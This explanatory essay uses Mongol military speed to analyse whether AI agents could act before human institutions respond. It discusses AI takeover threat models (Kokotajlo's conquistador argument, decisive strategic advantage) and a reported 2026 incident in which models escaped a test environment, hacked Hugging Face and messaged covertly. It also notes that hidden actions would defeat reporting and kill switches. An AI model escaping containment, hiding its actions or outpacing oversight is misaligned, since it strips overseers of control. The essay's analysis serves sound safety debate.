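# The Mongol speed advantage as an analogy for AI systems that act faster than human institutions

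## How Mongol armies gained time on their enemies

The Mongol Empire began in 1206, when the tribes of the Mongolian steppe chose a leader named Temüjin as Chinggis Khan, usually called Genghis Khan in English. Over the following decades his armies and those of his heirs, though often outnumbered, conquered northern China, Central Asia, Iran and the Russian principalities, and in April 1241 they defeated the armies of Poland and Hungary within days of each other. Historians credit discipline, archery, promotion by merit and many other factors, but one common explanation is that Mongol armies moved, communicated and decided faster than their enemies could respond.

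That lead in time can be compared with the speed of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task through many steps of their own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent can take its next step in seconds, whereas a court, a regulator or a military staff may need days or years to react. Whether the comparison is useful depends on where the Mongols' lead came from. It came from fast messages, armies that fed themselves on the move, decisions made early or on the spot, and surprise, with fast horses contributing less than one might expect.

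### Messages

Official messages travelled by the yam, a network of relay stations that kept fresh horses for messengers. Silverstein points out in *Postal Systems in the Pre-Modern Islamic World* that the "post" in such a postal system refers to the people and mounts posted at intervals along a route. A rider who changes horses at each station doesn't have to wait for a tired animal to recover, and if the riders change too, the message can keep moving while they sleep. Kim (2022), in *The Postal Relay System in Western Asia under the Mongol Rule*, dates the first stations to about 1229, under Chinggis's son Ögedei. Stations on the roads between Karakorum, the Mongol capital, and north China were about 30 km apart.

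The best figure for speed comes from Iran some seventy years later. Ghazan Khan, who ruled there from 1295 to 1304, kept fifteen horses ready at stations about 18 km apart on the main roads, and mounted couriers riding in relays could cover about 360 km in 24 hours. At that rate, news from the eastern frontier would reach the capital, Tabriz, in three to four days. Each courier carried a note of his departure time, and the keeper at the next station marked it if the courier arrived more than an hour late. The figure calls for caution because it comes from Rashid al-Din, a minister who had advised Ghazan on the reform. A second chronicler, Waṣṣāf, gives the same daily distance, but as what the khan expected of his couriers. He also says they covered more than a thousand farsang in a week, or upwards of 850 km a day, which is over twice that distance.

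Marco Polo's famous figure for urgent messages is 250 to 300 miles (400 to 480 km) in a day. Pow (2020) objects mainly that casual accounts apply this figure to the whole empire in the 1240s, although Polo was describing late thirteenth-century China, which had a large population and well-stocked stations. The network on the western steppe had long gaps in the 1240s, and the friar William of Rubruck, who crossed the steppe in 1253, often rode three days without meeting a station.

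Pow tests the point on the well-known story that the Mongols left Europe in 1242 because they had heard of Ögedei's death. Ögedei died on 11 December 1241 and the withdrawal was under way by the end of March, so the news had at most 110 days to arrive. The travel times Pow assembles put the journey from Mongolia to the Danube at roughly 164 to 174 days. Most of these times are for envoys, who slept at night and carried baggage, and an express relay would surely have been faster by some margin. But an official Chinese history also gives more than 200 days for urgent riding on relay horses between Beijing and the western steppe, which is hard to reconcile with anything like Polo's speed.

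360 km a day is a reasonable estimate for a well-kept road in Iran around 1300. Nobody has a good estimate for the edge of the empire in 1241, where the fighting was, but the speed there was probably much lower.

The network was also expensive. Fielding, in *Passports, Inns, and Express Delivery in the Thirteenth Century*, counts more than 1,400 posthouses and about 50,000 horses in China alone by the end of Kublai Khan's reign, with nearby settlements bearing most of the cost. A messenger carried a metal tablet that entitled him to horses and provisions at once, so he lost no time bargaining at each stop. But people also abused this authority. In Iran, Kim writes, princes, princesses and officials sent so many envoys on private business that Ghazan refused relay horses to anyone without his signature or seal.

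### Movement that fed itself

Armies were far slower than couriers. Smith (2007), in *Hülegü Moves West*, finds that the army that set out against Russia and eastern Europe in 1236 covered about 3,000 miles from Mongolia to the Volga in six months, or 16.7 miles (27 km) a day. He regards this as close to top speed for a Mongol force on a long march. The horses limited the pace. A steppe pony living on grass should walk for only about four hours a day, at four miles an hour, because it needs the rest of the daylight to graze.

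For comparison, *New Acquisitions* (2019), a historian's blog post on marching speeds, gives 12 miles (19 km) a day as the rule of thumb for an ordinary army. Over a long campaign, the Mongols were perhaps two-fifths faster than infantry, a useful but not overwhelming margin. They stood out because they could keep up the pace for half a year without a supply train, and could go much faster for a few days when it mattered.

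Both abilities depended on remounts, spare horses led along so that a rider can change mounts and keep moving. According to Smith, a 600-pound pony can carry only about 100 pounds for long, and a Mongol rider exceeded that load. He therefore rode each pony for a day and then rested it for several, so a soldier usually brought five. Smith estimates that with only three, the daily march would fall from 16 miles to about nine. Other counts vary. World History Encyclopedia gives up to 16 spare horses per man, while a *Military History Quarterly* article on HistoryNet reports a range of two to 18 horses in the records and agrees with most historians on five or six.

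The same herd also fed the soldiers. According to HistoryNet, five horses and one or two sheep could sustain a soldier for up to eight months, largely on fermented mare's milk. As a last resort, the soldiers ate the ponies. The ponies needed only pasture, whereas larger horses require fodder and wagons to haul it, as *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire* explains. If necessary, a steppe pony could survive on bark, leaves and roots.

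This freedom depended on pasture. Tens of thousands of men with five horses each strip a pasture quickly, so a large Mongol army had to spread out and keep moving. Where the grass gave out or the task required heavy equipment, the army slowed down. Hülegü, a grandson of Chinggis, set out for Baghdad in 1254 and took more than three years to reach the city, which he still captured. Smith calculates that the army averaged about four miles a day, or five to six on the days when it moved. He attributes the slow pace to siege engineers and their ox-wagons, bad weather, recruiting along the way, many banquets and possibly fewer ponies per man.

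Most of the apparent conflict between sources comes from comparing forced marches with sustained ones. Slappy (2010), in *Command and Control Began with Subotai Bahadur, the Thirteenth Century Mongol General*, reports that the main column entered Hungary at 40 miles (64 km) a day through snow. Onon (2001), in *The Art of War under Chinggis Qahan (Genghis Khan)*, reports a ride of 130 miles in two days in Afghanistan in 1221, about 105 km a day. World History Encyclopedia puts a single day's ride at 95 to 120 km. These figures are consistent with Smith's 27 km a day because they describe a day or two of hard riding, while his describes six months.

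Onon describes an implausibly fast ride in 1213, when an army supposedly retreated 170 miles (274 km) from a city over six days and then rode back in a single night to surprise it. If the night lasted twelve hours, the whole army would have had to average about 23 km an hour in the dark. Ghazan's couriers averaged only 15 km an hour, even with a fresh horse every 18 km.

### Decision

Long preparation made many of the Mongols' quickest moves possible. An assembly of princes and generals decided in 1235 to invade Russia and Hungary, and by Slappy's account the general Subotai then spent two years building up troops. He expected the whole conquest to take eighteen years. During the Russian campaign, his spies reported on the rivalries and family ties among the rulers further west, so by 1241 the Mongols had already settled questions that their opponents had barely begun to consider.

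*Thirteenth Century Mongol Warfare* (Pittard, 1994) describes the same habit in the war of 1219 against Khwarezm, an empire that stretched across Central Asia and Iran. Chinggis gathered his army on the Irtysh River and waited there for months while the horses fattened and the reserves trained. Spies posing as merchants mapped the routes ahead. Pittard is not reliable on every detail (he places one conquered Central Asian kingdom in Nepal), but the pattern appears elsewhere. Smith notes that before Hülegü marched, envoys went ahead to reserve the pastures along his route and build bridges.

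Once a campaign had begun, commanders received an objective and chose how to achieve it. In 1241 two princes took about 20,000 men into Poland to keep Polish forces away from Hungary. They won a battle at Legnica on 9 April and turned south to rejoin Subotai without waiting for instructions. Slappy puts the distance between the columns at 400 to 600 miles at times. Even at Ghazan's courier speed, sending a question that far and getting an answer would have taken between three and a half and five and a half days. Delegation avoided this delay entirely, while faster horses could only have shortened it.

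Some writers see evidence of fast messages in this campaign as well. The Mongols attacked the main Hungarian army at Mohi on 10 April, the day after Legnica, and Slappy cites the historian John Man's inference that word of the victory at Legnica had travelled 450 km in 36 hours. Messengers would have had to cross snowbound mountains in enemy country at 300 km a day, close to the best rate on Ghazan's prepared roads. This seems unlikely given Pow's account of the network in the west. Coincidence or a timetable agreed in advance could explain the dates without any message, and Smith shows Hülegü's separate corps following such a timetable in 1256.

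### Surprise

Planning and remounts made the Mongols quicker. Surprise left their enemies less time to react, and it did not always require speed.

Two manoeuvres in the war against Khwarezm show how the Mongols gained time. According to Pittard, Chinggis's son Jochi led 30,000 men into the Fergana valley as a feint, drawing a Khwarezmian army of 50,000 south while the main Mongol force was still assembling elsewhere. Later, in 1220, Chinggis led a column through the Kizil Kum desert, which the defenders thought impassable, and emerged at Bukhara, far behind their front. The crossing took several months, according to Onon, but the shah had no response ready because he expected the attack from another direction.

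Master Roger, an Italian cleric who was in Hungary during the Mongol invasion, wrote that the Mongols first withdrew four or five days' distance from the border and left the land next to it untouched. HistoryNet quotes his explanation that they wanted to save fodder for their return and keep news of themselves from reaching the Hungarians. When they came back, their horses fed on fresh grass up to the frontier, and the army could then fight for about a week without worrying much about supplies.

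The Mongols broke through the Verecke Pass in the Carpathians on 12 March 1241. A smaller troop, chasing the Hungarian commander who had held the pass, reached Pest by 15 March (Horváth 2009, *Vác The heart of the Danube Bend*). Messengers told King Béla that same day that the eastern defences had fallen, and by then some of the Mongol horsemen were within half a day's march. Béla had received general warnings long before, but his lords were still gathering.

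### Measuring a lead in time

Four terms make it possible to compare such cases with quite different ones. *Cycle time* is how long a side takes to observe, decide and act once. *Tempo* is how quickly it does this compared with its opponent. *Response time* is the time from an opponent's action to an effective response, which is the sum of the times needed to detect the action, decide and act. *Moves before a response* is the number of cycles the attacker completes before the defender responds effectively, calculated by dividing the defender's response time by the attacker's cycle time.

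Suppose, using invented round numbers, that an army crosses a border 300 km from the capital and advances at a forced-march pace of 60 km a day. News of the crossing travels 100 km a day.

warning time = (distance ÷ army speed) − (distance ÷ news speed) = 300/60 − 300/100 = 5 − 3 = 2 days

The king has two days of warning. His army is a levy, so lords must call up men from their estates, which takes weeks, say three. With three days for the news to arrive, one day to decide and 21 days to assemble, he needs 25 days to respond. If the invaders need five days to ride to a target, deal with it and pick the next, they make five moves in that time.

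Doubling the speed of the king's messengers would barely help him, because the levy would still take three weeks. The news would arrive after a day and a half, his response time would fall to 23.5 days, and the invaders would still get 4.7 moves. If the messengers stayed slow but the king kept a standing force that could act within a day, his response time would drop to five days and the invaders would get one move.

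The invaders' speed also matters less than one might think. At Smith's sustained rate of 27 km a day, they would need about eleven days to reach the capital, which leaves the king about eight days of warning. The levy would still be two weeks late. In this example, most of the attacker's lead comes from the defender's slow muster, and a fairly ordinary army would have much of the same lead. Something similar was probably true of the real campaigns, although the invented numbers cannot prove it.

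A weakness of the ratio is that it counts all moves equally, so five raids on villages score the same as five captured fortresses. A large number of moves before a response is alarming only if some of them do harm that the response cannot undo.

### Two senses of "outpacing"

These measures apply fairly directly to AI agents, because an agent works in repeated cycles of observing, deciding and acting. To fix a bug, for example, it reads the files, changes some code, runs a test, looks at the result and tries again. The response time is how long people take to notice that the agent is doing something wrong, decide to step in and cut off its access.

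In the Mongol analogy, the claim that AI outpaces institutions means that a system acts before anyone can intervene. People also use the claim to describe a different problem, the *pacing problem*, which is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules made for it. In that case, an industry outpaces institutions over a period of years. For example, a legislature may spend three years on a law about one kind of product and find that companies have moved on to another.

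Either problem can occur without the other. A trading program can lose a fortune in minutes under rules that have been settled for decades, and a chatbot that does nothing until somebody types a question can still raise issues that lawmakers did not foresee. The remedies also differ. Quicker lawmaking would ease the pacing problem, but even an up-to-date statute does not stop an agent that finishes its task in four minutes. Somebody needs the authority and the means to stop the agent before it starts.

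The Mongol comparison applies mainly to AI systems that act before anyone can intervene. In March 1241, Béla's army needed weeks to assemble and he had half a day. No reform of Hungarian law that spring would have helped him. Much public comment on AI and speed is instead about the pacing problem, in which legislatures lag behind technology. Evidence of that lag is little help in judging whether anyone could halt a particular agent in time.

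The comparison between Mongol armies and AI systems is an inference. The historians cited here wrote about horses, grass and couriers, and writers on AI takeover have used the Spanish conquests in the Americas as an analogy far more often than the Mongols. Matching the yam courier network to the links between AI agents, or pasture to computing power, needs separate evidence in each case, and some of the matches may well fail.

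## Three views of what speed would give an AI

Writers who agree that AI will think and act faster than people draw very different conclusions. Some believe that a modest lead would let one AI system, or a few people using one, defeat opponents with far greater resources. Others believe the lead would matter less than it seems, because building things, testing them and persuading people would still take about as long as they do now. A third group thinks the main problems are careless companies and missing rules, and that regulators know how to deal with both.

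### The case that a small lead can win

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that an AI would not need overwhelming power to take over the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, starts from three conquests of the early sixteenth century:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatan in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, hoping to take the Aztec empire of several million people. He found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, and governed through the captive emperor. In 1520 the city rebelled and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés retook it the following year.
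- Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, took him hostage and gave orders through him, and later ruled through puppets.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. In several battles his opponents had more cannon than he did.

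Better weapons explain part of this, but Kokotajlo doubts that they explain all of it. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, Kokotajlo doesn't think they would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better. It is also unlikely that one corner of Europe produced so many exceptional commanders at once. He guesses that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning gained from experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while their opponents were meeting such visitors for the first time.

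All three men won with a tiny share of the world's resources and despite rivals on their own side. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he invaded, and he had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI somewhat better than its rivals at strategy, persuasion and cyberwarfare might take over without any new physical technology. It could start as an adviser to one human faction and become the real ruler once that faction had won.

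Speed plays only an indirect part in this argument. The conquistadors' advantage was what they had already learned, and the Incas had no time to catch up. This advantage had much the same effect as the Mongols' speed. When Pizarro seized the emperor, the Inca forces nearby backed away, probably in part because they feared for his life. They had detected the attack at once and had soldiers at hand, so most of the delay came from deciding how to respond.

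An earlier essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), estimates how many years ahead an actor would have to be to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. Kokotajlo borrows the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He thinks that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest country was at least 400 points ahead of the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, a single warship of a new type could sometimes have beaten every older ship afloat. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, the 30-year lead shrinks to between three years and about three and a half months.

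The usual objection is that no single project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers that it doesn't have to, because it can use everyone else's published work while keeping its own work secret. Suppose, for illustration, that one project makes 12 innovations a month and nine others make ten each. If all of them publish half, the leader can use 57 new innovations a month (its own 12 and 45 from the others), and each rival can use 56. After three years, the leader is about 19 days ahead. If nobody publishes, it is about seven months ahead. That lead would be enough only if progress ran at least 50 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

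So the argument needs nearly complete secrecy, or a leader whose research speeds up as its innovations accumulate. Kokotajlo expects the second, and thinks AI projects leak less than whole economies do. England, for example, tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even if many projects were advancing together. The rivals could also pool their work. Kokotajlo replies that research alliances are hard to run and that a successful one would itself be a project with a decisive lead. That is true, but a broad alliance of companies or governments is a much less alarming winner than one uncontrolled AI.

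Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have a much larger lead in mind. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, they work out what existing hardware would permit. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. They allow a thousand transistor operations, one after another, for every firing of a neuron:

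1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

A digital mind could then think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, completing a year of human thought in 53 minutes. This is a claim about what physics allows, not a measurement of current models' speed. Yudkowsky and Soares add that such minds would not sleep, could copy themselves and could share what they learned. They think a strong lead in only one or two of these areas might be decisive, and they too cite the conquistadors.

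*On Overhangs and Technological Change* uses the Mongols as its main example. An overhang is a resource that has built up far beyond what a new process needs, so that the process runs very fast once it starts, like fire in a dry forest. Medieval Eurasia had accumulated people, horses and land. According to the post, the Mongols were the first to combine stirrups, powerful bows, manoeuvre warfare and a desire for conquest, and nobody else could copy the whole combination in time. They also had to reach a certain size, because a horde of ten thousand mounted archers could grow in a way that a single archer could not. Such a change is hard to organise against once it has begun, and people find the danger hard to believe in before then.

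The post is about technological change in general, so applying it to AI is an inference. A natural candidate for an overhang is the world's networked computers, many of which are poorly secured. An AI that could break into them could run more copies of itself without anyone building more computers.

### Do the conquests support it?

Matthew Barnett, who debated the conquest post with Kokotajlo, objected that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox and other Old World infections spread among people who had no immunity. An epidemic killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico, smallpox wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command before the final siege. Barnett compared the Americas with Africa, where people had immunity and Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century. If he is right,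 the conquests show the danger of pandemics, including ones that an AI might engineer, but are weak evidence about what a small lead in skill can achieve.

Kokotajlo's two main replies were that plague played no part in Afonso's success, and that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, a force facing odds of 10,000 to one would still have faced 1,000 to one. Barnett objected that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its ability to act together, so its strength falls by much more than 90%. Kokotajlo answered that the losses at the time were probably closer to half.

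Kokotajlo first added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories, and he still recommended the post in a later collection, *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*.

The order of events in Mexico gives Kokotajlo some support, since Cortés was ruling through the emperor before smallpox arrived. But Cortés then lost Tenochtitlan and retook it only after the epidemic. After reading one of the histories, Kokotajlo estimated that without disease Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%. If the chance was close to 10%, disease would be the main reason he won. In Peru the epidemic and the civil war came before Pizarro's conquest, so nobody can say how he would have done without them. The remaining case is Afonso, who had better ships than his opponents and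 was taking ports rather than empires.

"Small force" also needs qualification. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies fought 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so the two sides may well have been similar in size. In Peru, Spanish dominance was not complete until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. Cortés and Pizarro each seized the ruler quickly, but most of the conquering came afterwards, with a great deal of local help.

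Kokotajlo's three cases may also be unrepresentative, because he looked for successful conquerors. He points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so the Spaniards did not succeed there after failing against a long list of others. He also predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that he would find a similar story from the same period, and came across Afonso that way. This is better than picking three favourites, but a proper test would list every small expedition with comparable weapons and experience and count how many won. The Spaniards did much less well against the Maya, for instance, who had no single empire to capture.

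The Mongol conquests avoid some of these problems and are a better case than Cortés's conquest of Mexico for the claim that an army can win by acting before its enemy responds. The histories discussed earlier explain the Mongols' victories without an epidemic that killed the defenders and spared the invaders. Their opponents already had horses and steel, so novelty explains less than it does in Mexico. The Mongols' advantage in tempo is also much clearer.

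The Mongols are a worse example than Cortés for the claim that a tiny force can conquer a much larger society. The 20,000 men who rode into Poland in 1241 were a detachment, but they were still forty times as many as Cortés landed with. They also had a large state and years of preparation behind them. An AI that had just escaped from its developer would be more like Cortés, while one that already ran much of a country's army or economy would be more like the Mongols.

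Kokotajlo doesn't rely on the Mongols. He mentions Genghis Khan alongside Alexander the Great as a conqueror who may simply have been very good or very lucky. That seems a little hasty, since Subotai and Hülegü went on winning after Genghis died. But choosing the Mongols as the example is also selective, since steppe riders had used stirrups and composite bows for centuries before 1206, and most conquered nothing on this scale.

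This is awkward for the overhang account, which also describes the Mongols' victims as small, generally peaceful duchies. That description doesn't fit northern China or Khwarezm. If the horses, bows and pasture had been there all along, the new factor was probably a political leader who got the tribes to act together.

### The case that the world sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. Someone has to invent a method and turn it into a product, then people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Each stage can only go so fast, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones.

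Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Institutions can be slow even when delay is plainly expensive. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that faster thinking helps every task equally. More computation gives a decisive advantage in chess, but they expect a trained team with fairly simple tools to forecast an election nearly as accurately as the available information allows. They make a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, thinking 10,000 times as fast would add little to the political judgement that Kokotajlo credits with the conquest of Mexico.

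In *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (*Nautilus*, 2024), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder agrees with the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that AI will soon outsmart humans and then improve its own algorithms, but she disagrees with his prediction that an explosion in science and industry will soon follow. He expected the most advanced models to need 100 gigawatts by 2030, roughly the output of a hundred ordinary power plants, and robots to build factories that make more robots.

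Hossenfelder replies that nobody can scale up one advanced product without scaling up all its components, which takes mines, transport, permits and people. The physics laboratory CERN spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider. She also thinks AI will run short of data, because much of what people know about handling physical objects is not written down.

She ends with a list of failed forecasts of human-level AI, starting in 1960. These only weakly support her argument, since she expects such AI soon herself. Her point about supply chains is stronger. It is an instance of Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that speeding up one part of a task cannot save more time than that part took.

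Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because each round of practice had to be safe, with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and concludes that the software was simply bad at learning from limited data, a weakness that can be reduced. This is a good answer about learning time, but it is less helpful on how long regulators would take to be convinced that a million identical new drivers were safe.

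The group's other main reply is that the boldest adopters set the pace. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI tools for predicting sepsis, but many doctors started asking ChatGPT about their patients. The adopters who matter most in the AI Futures Project's scenario are AI companies, governments and militaries. An AI company can use its newest model for research as soon as it works. On forecasting, the group sees no reason for the limit to be at the level of today's best human teams, since those teams surpassed earlier experts.

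Slow adoption, however, offers little protection against an AI agent that breaks into a computer network, because the agent can act whether or not the network's owner has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this in a follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they explain that their economic argument rests on slow diffusion and their argument about misuse is separate. To counter misuse, they favour resilience, meaning many defences spread across society, over keeping powerful models out of circulation, which depends on a single chokepoint. A reader can accept their economic argument and still doubt that those defences would react in time.

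Their position has shifted somewhat. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would not lead to superintelligence because the outside bottlenecks would remain. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. This is a concession to Kokotajlo, whose group's forecasts depend in practice on such a discontinuity, although the group describes the growth as continuous and very steep.

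Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they want to know how to make the trials faster. They also say that existing institutions need serious reform, so they treat slowness as partly a fault to correct as well as a limit on AI.

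### The case that the gap is one of governance

Kate Klonick, a law professor, thinks that talk of unstoppable machines leads lawmakers to the wrong remedies. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) responds to OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI presented the incident as a sign of how capable its models were. In Klonick's view, an ordinary company had disabled its own safeguards and set up its containment badly, with no outside oversight and no clear liability for the harm.

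Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise it. The day after the disclosure, two members of Congress presented the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build the means to shut down or suspend their systems. Klonick objects to the kill switch because she thinks it addresses an overly powerful machine, when the evidence points to a company that cut corners. The government also already has something close to a kill switch, since in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use.

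A poor choice now could also last a long time. Klonick compares it with the rules that led to cookie notices on websites, which survive although they achieve relatively little. She prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for the tests that companies run on their own models. Most existing and proposed AI regulation doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, which is where this incident began.

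Klonick's diagnosis, like the example of the king and his levy, puts most of the problem on the defender's side. But her remedies mostly work before or after an incident. An auditor might find a badly built test environment before a model gets out, and the threat of liability gives the company a reason to listen. Neither helps stop an agent that has already escaped. A kill switch shortens the last step of the response, but somebody must first notice the problem and decide to use it. The two approaches seem more complementary than she suggests.

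Careless containment and a capable model could both explain the escape, since a weaker model might never have found the way out. Klonick grants that safety researchers had warned of this kind of event for years, and that enthusiasts had dismissed the warnings as speculative. If models keep improving, a test environment that is competently built by one year's standards may be inadequate the next, and auditors will have to raise their standards at the same rate.

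### What the disagreement turns on

Much of this depends on questions that people can investigate, such as how well AIs coordinate. Cortés needed tens of thousands of allies, and the Mongol columns in Poland and Hungary had to follow one plan while hundreds of miles apart. Kokotajlo expects AIs to be good at coordinating even while they compete fiercely. If agents lose track of shared plans or spoil each other's work, a million fast copies could achieve much less than one would expect from their number.

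AI agents would also need supplies. Mongol ponies ate grass that was already there, while an AI agent needs computers, electricity and usually money, all of which belong to somebody. Hossenfelder's objection is strongest if the AI must build its own data centres, and much weaker if it can rent or steal what it needs.

How long an institution takes to decide depends partly on whether officials already have the power to act or must first obtain it. Before they can decide anything, somebody has to notice a problem. Much of Klonick's programme assumes that companies will detect incidents and can then report them. An agent that hides its actions would defeat that part of the programme, as well as the kill switch. The Mongols' lead in 1241 would also have been much smaller if Béla had known early where they would break through.

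Physical limits have to be examined separately for each goal. Narayanan and Kapoor could easily be right about hospitals and wrong about computer networks, where an attack may need no factory, permit or clinical trial. How well defenders would adapt is harder to judge. If the conquistadors won largely through experience, as Kokotajlo believes, then defenders who survive a first attack gain some of that advantage too. Its value depends on how quickly they can use it compared with the time between model generations.

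## Communication and coordination among many agents

The yam gave the Mongols faster news than most of their enemies had. AI agents have no such lead over the people who might want to stop them, because both sides use the same networks. In March 1241, news that the Mongols had broken through the Carpathians took about three days to reach King Béla. Today an alert about a break-in can reach a security team on another continent in under a second, just as a message between two agents can.

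Any advantage in communication must therefore come from the senders and receivers. Agents read and write faster than people and may agree faster, and one operator can run thousands of copies at once. Sharing the network also helps defenders, because whoever runs it can record the agents' messages and cut them off. This defense has no obvious medieval counterpart, but it works only for channels the defenders know about. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) points out that supposedly isolated agents managed to exchange messages in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

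### Ten thousand agents on one problem

One of the largest known groups of cooperating agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents proved that it can, about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them.

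10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

880,000 ÷ 8,766 hours in a year ≈ 100 years

The 10,000 agents did about as much work in under four days as one agent could do in a century of continuous running. This estimate is rough because OpenAI moved agents between problems during the run. One agent working alone might not have needed a century, though. Zarov and colleagues note that nobody tried the problem with a single agent, and many of the 10,000 presumably duplicated each other's work or followed ideas that led nowhere.

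The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour. They mostly worked alone, writing around 48,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every message. Even so, a person who spent ten seconds on each message would need more than ten months without sleep to read them all. A defender who received every message instantly could still have no idea what the group was doing, unless other AI systems did the reading.

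OpenAI's staff directed much of the effort. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof and others for a disproof, and used the coding tool Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. They also gave the agents a solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. This is closer to a general staff directing many columns than to a swarm that organises itself. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

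Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof. In this case, the check took another 17 hours. Thousands of agents can fail harmlessly as long as one line of work succeeds, whereas an army that lost most of its 10,000 riders would be badly weakened.

### What extra agents add

Software projects give a better idea of how much each additional agent contributes. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch and measured the share of tests the rebuilt programs passed. The teams had no manager. Each agent announced which piece it would take, wrote and tested it, merged it into the shared code and posted anything useful it had learned.

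On one program, the document converter pandoc, a single agent reached 34%, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 agents reached only 55%. Larger teams were also much faster. The team of 128 passed 30% within half an hour and a team of eight within an hour and a half, while the single agent was still below 30% after two hours.

Zarov and colleagues also found that the main gain was in time. They trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. On average across 12 benchmarks, the company scored about as well as a single agent that wrote the same amount of text, but its estimated running time was roughly a third as long. For an attacker who has to finish before anyone responds, the time saved could matter more than a better score.

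Coordination takes up some of the time saved. Suppose that each line of communication uses a share *c* of an agent's working time. In a team of *n* agents, the share of time spent on coordination is:

- *c* × (*n* − 1) if everyone talks to everyone
- 2*c* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n* if messages only go up and down a chain of command

If every agent talks to every other, the time each spends coordinating keeps growing as the team grows. Under a chain of command, the average stays below twice the figure for a team of two, which Zarov and colleagues measured at 12%. At that rate, a team of nine would have spent 96% of its time coordinating if everyone had talked to everyone, and about 21% under a chain of command. The measured figure was 30%, so the agents had mostly settled into a hierarchy.

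Some tasks are hard to divide among agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents that had the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, the best type of team scored 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, the worst type scored 70% lower. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may lose less, but an agent still can't start a step that depends on an earlier result until it has that result.

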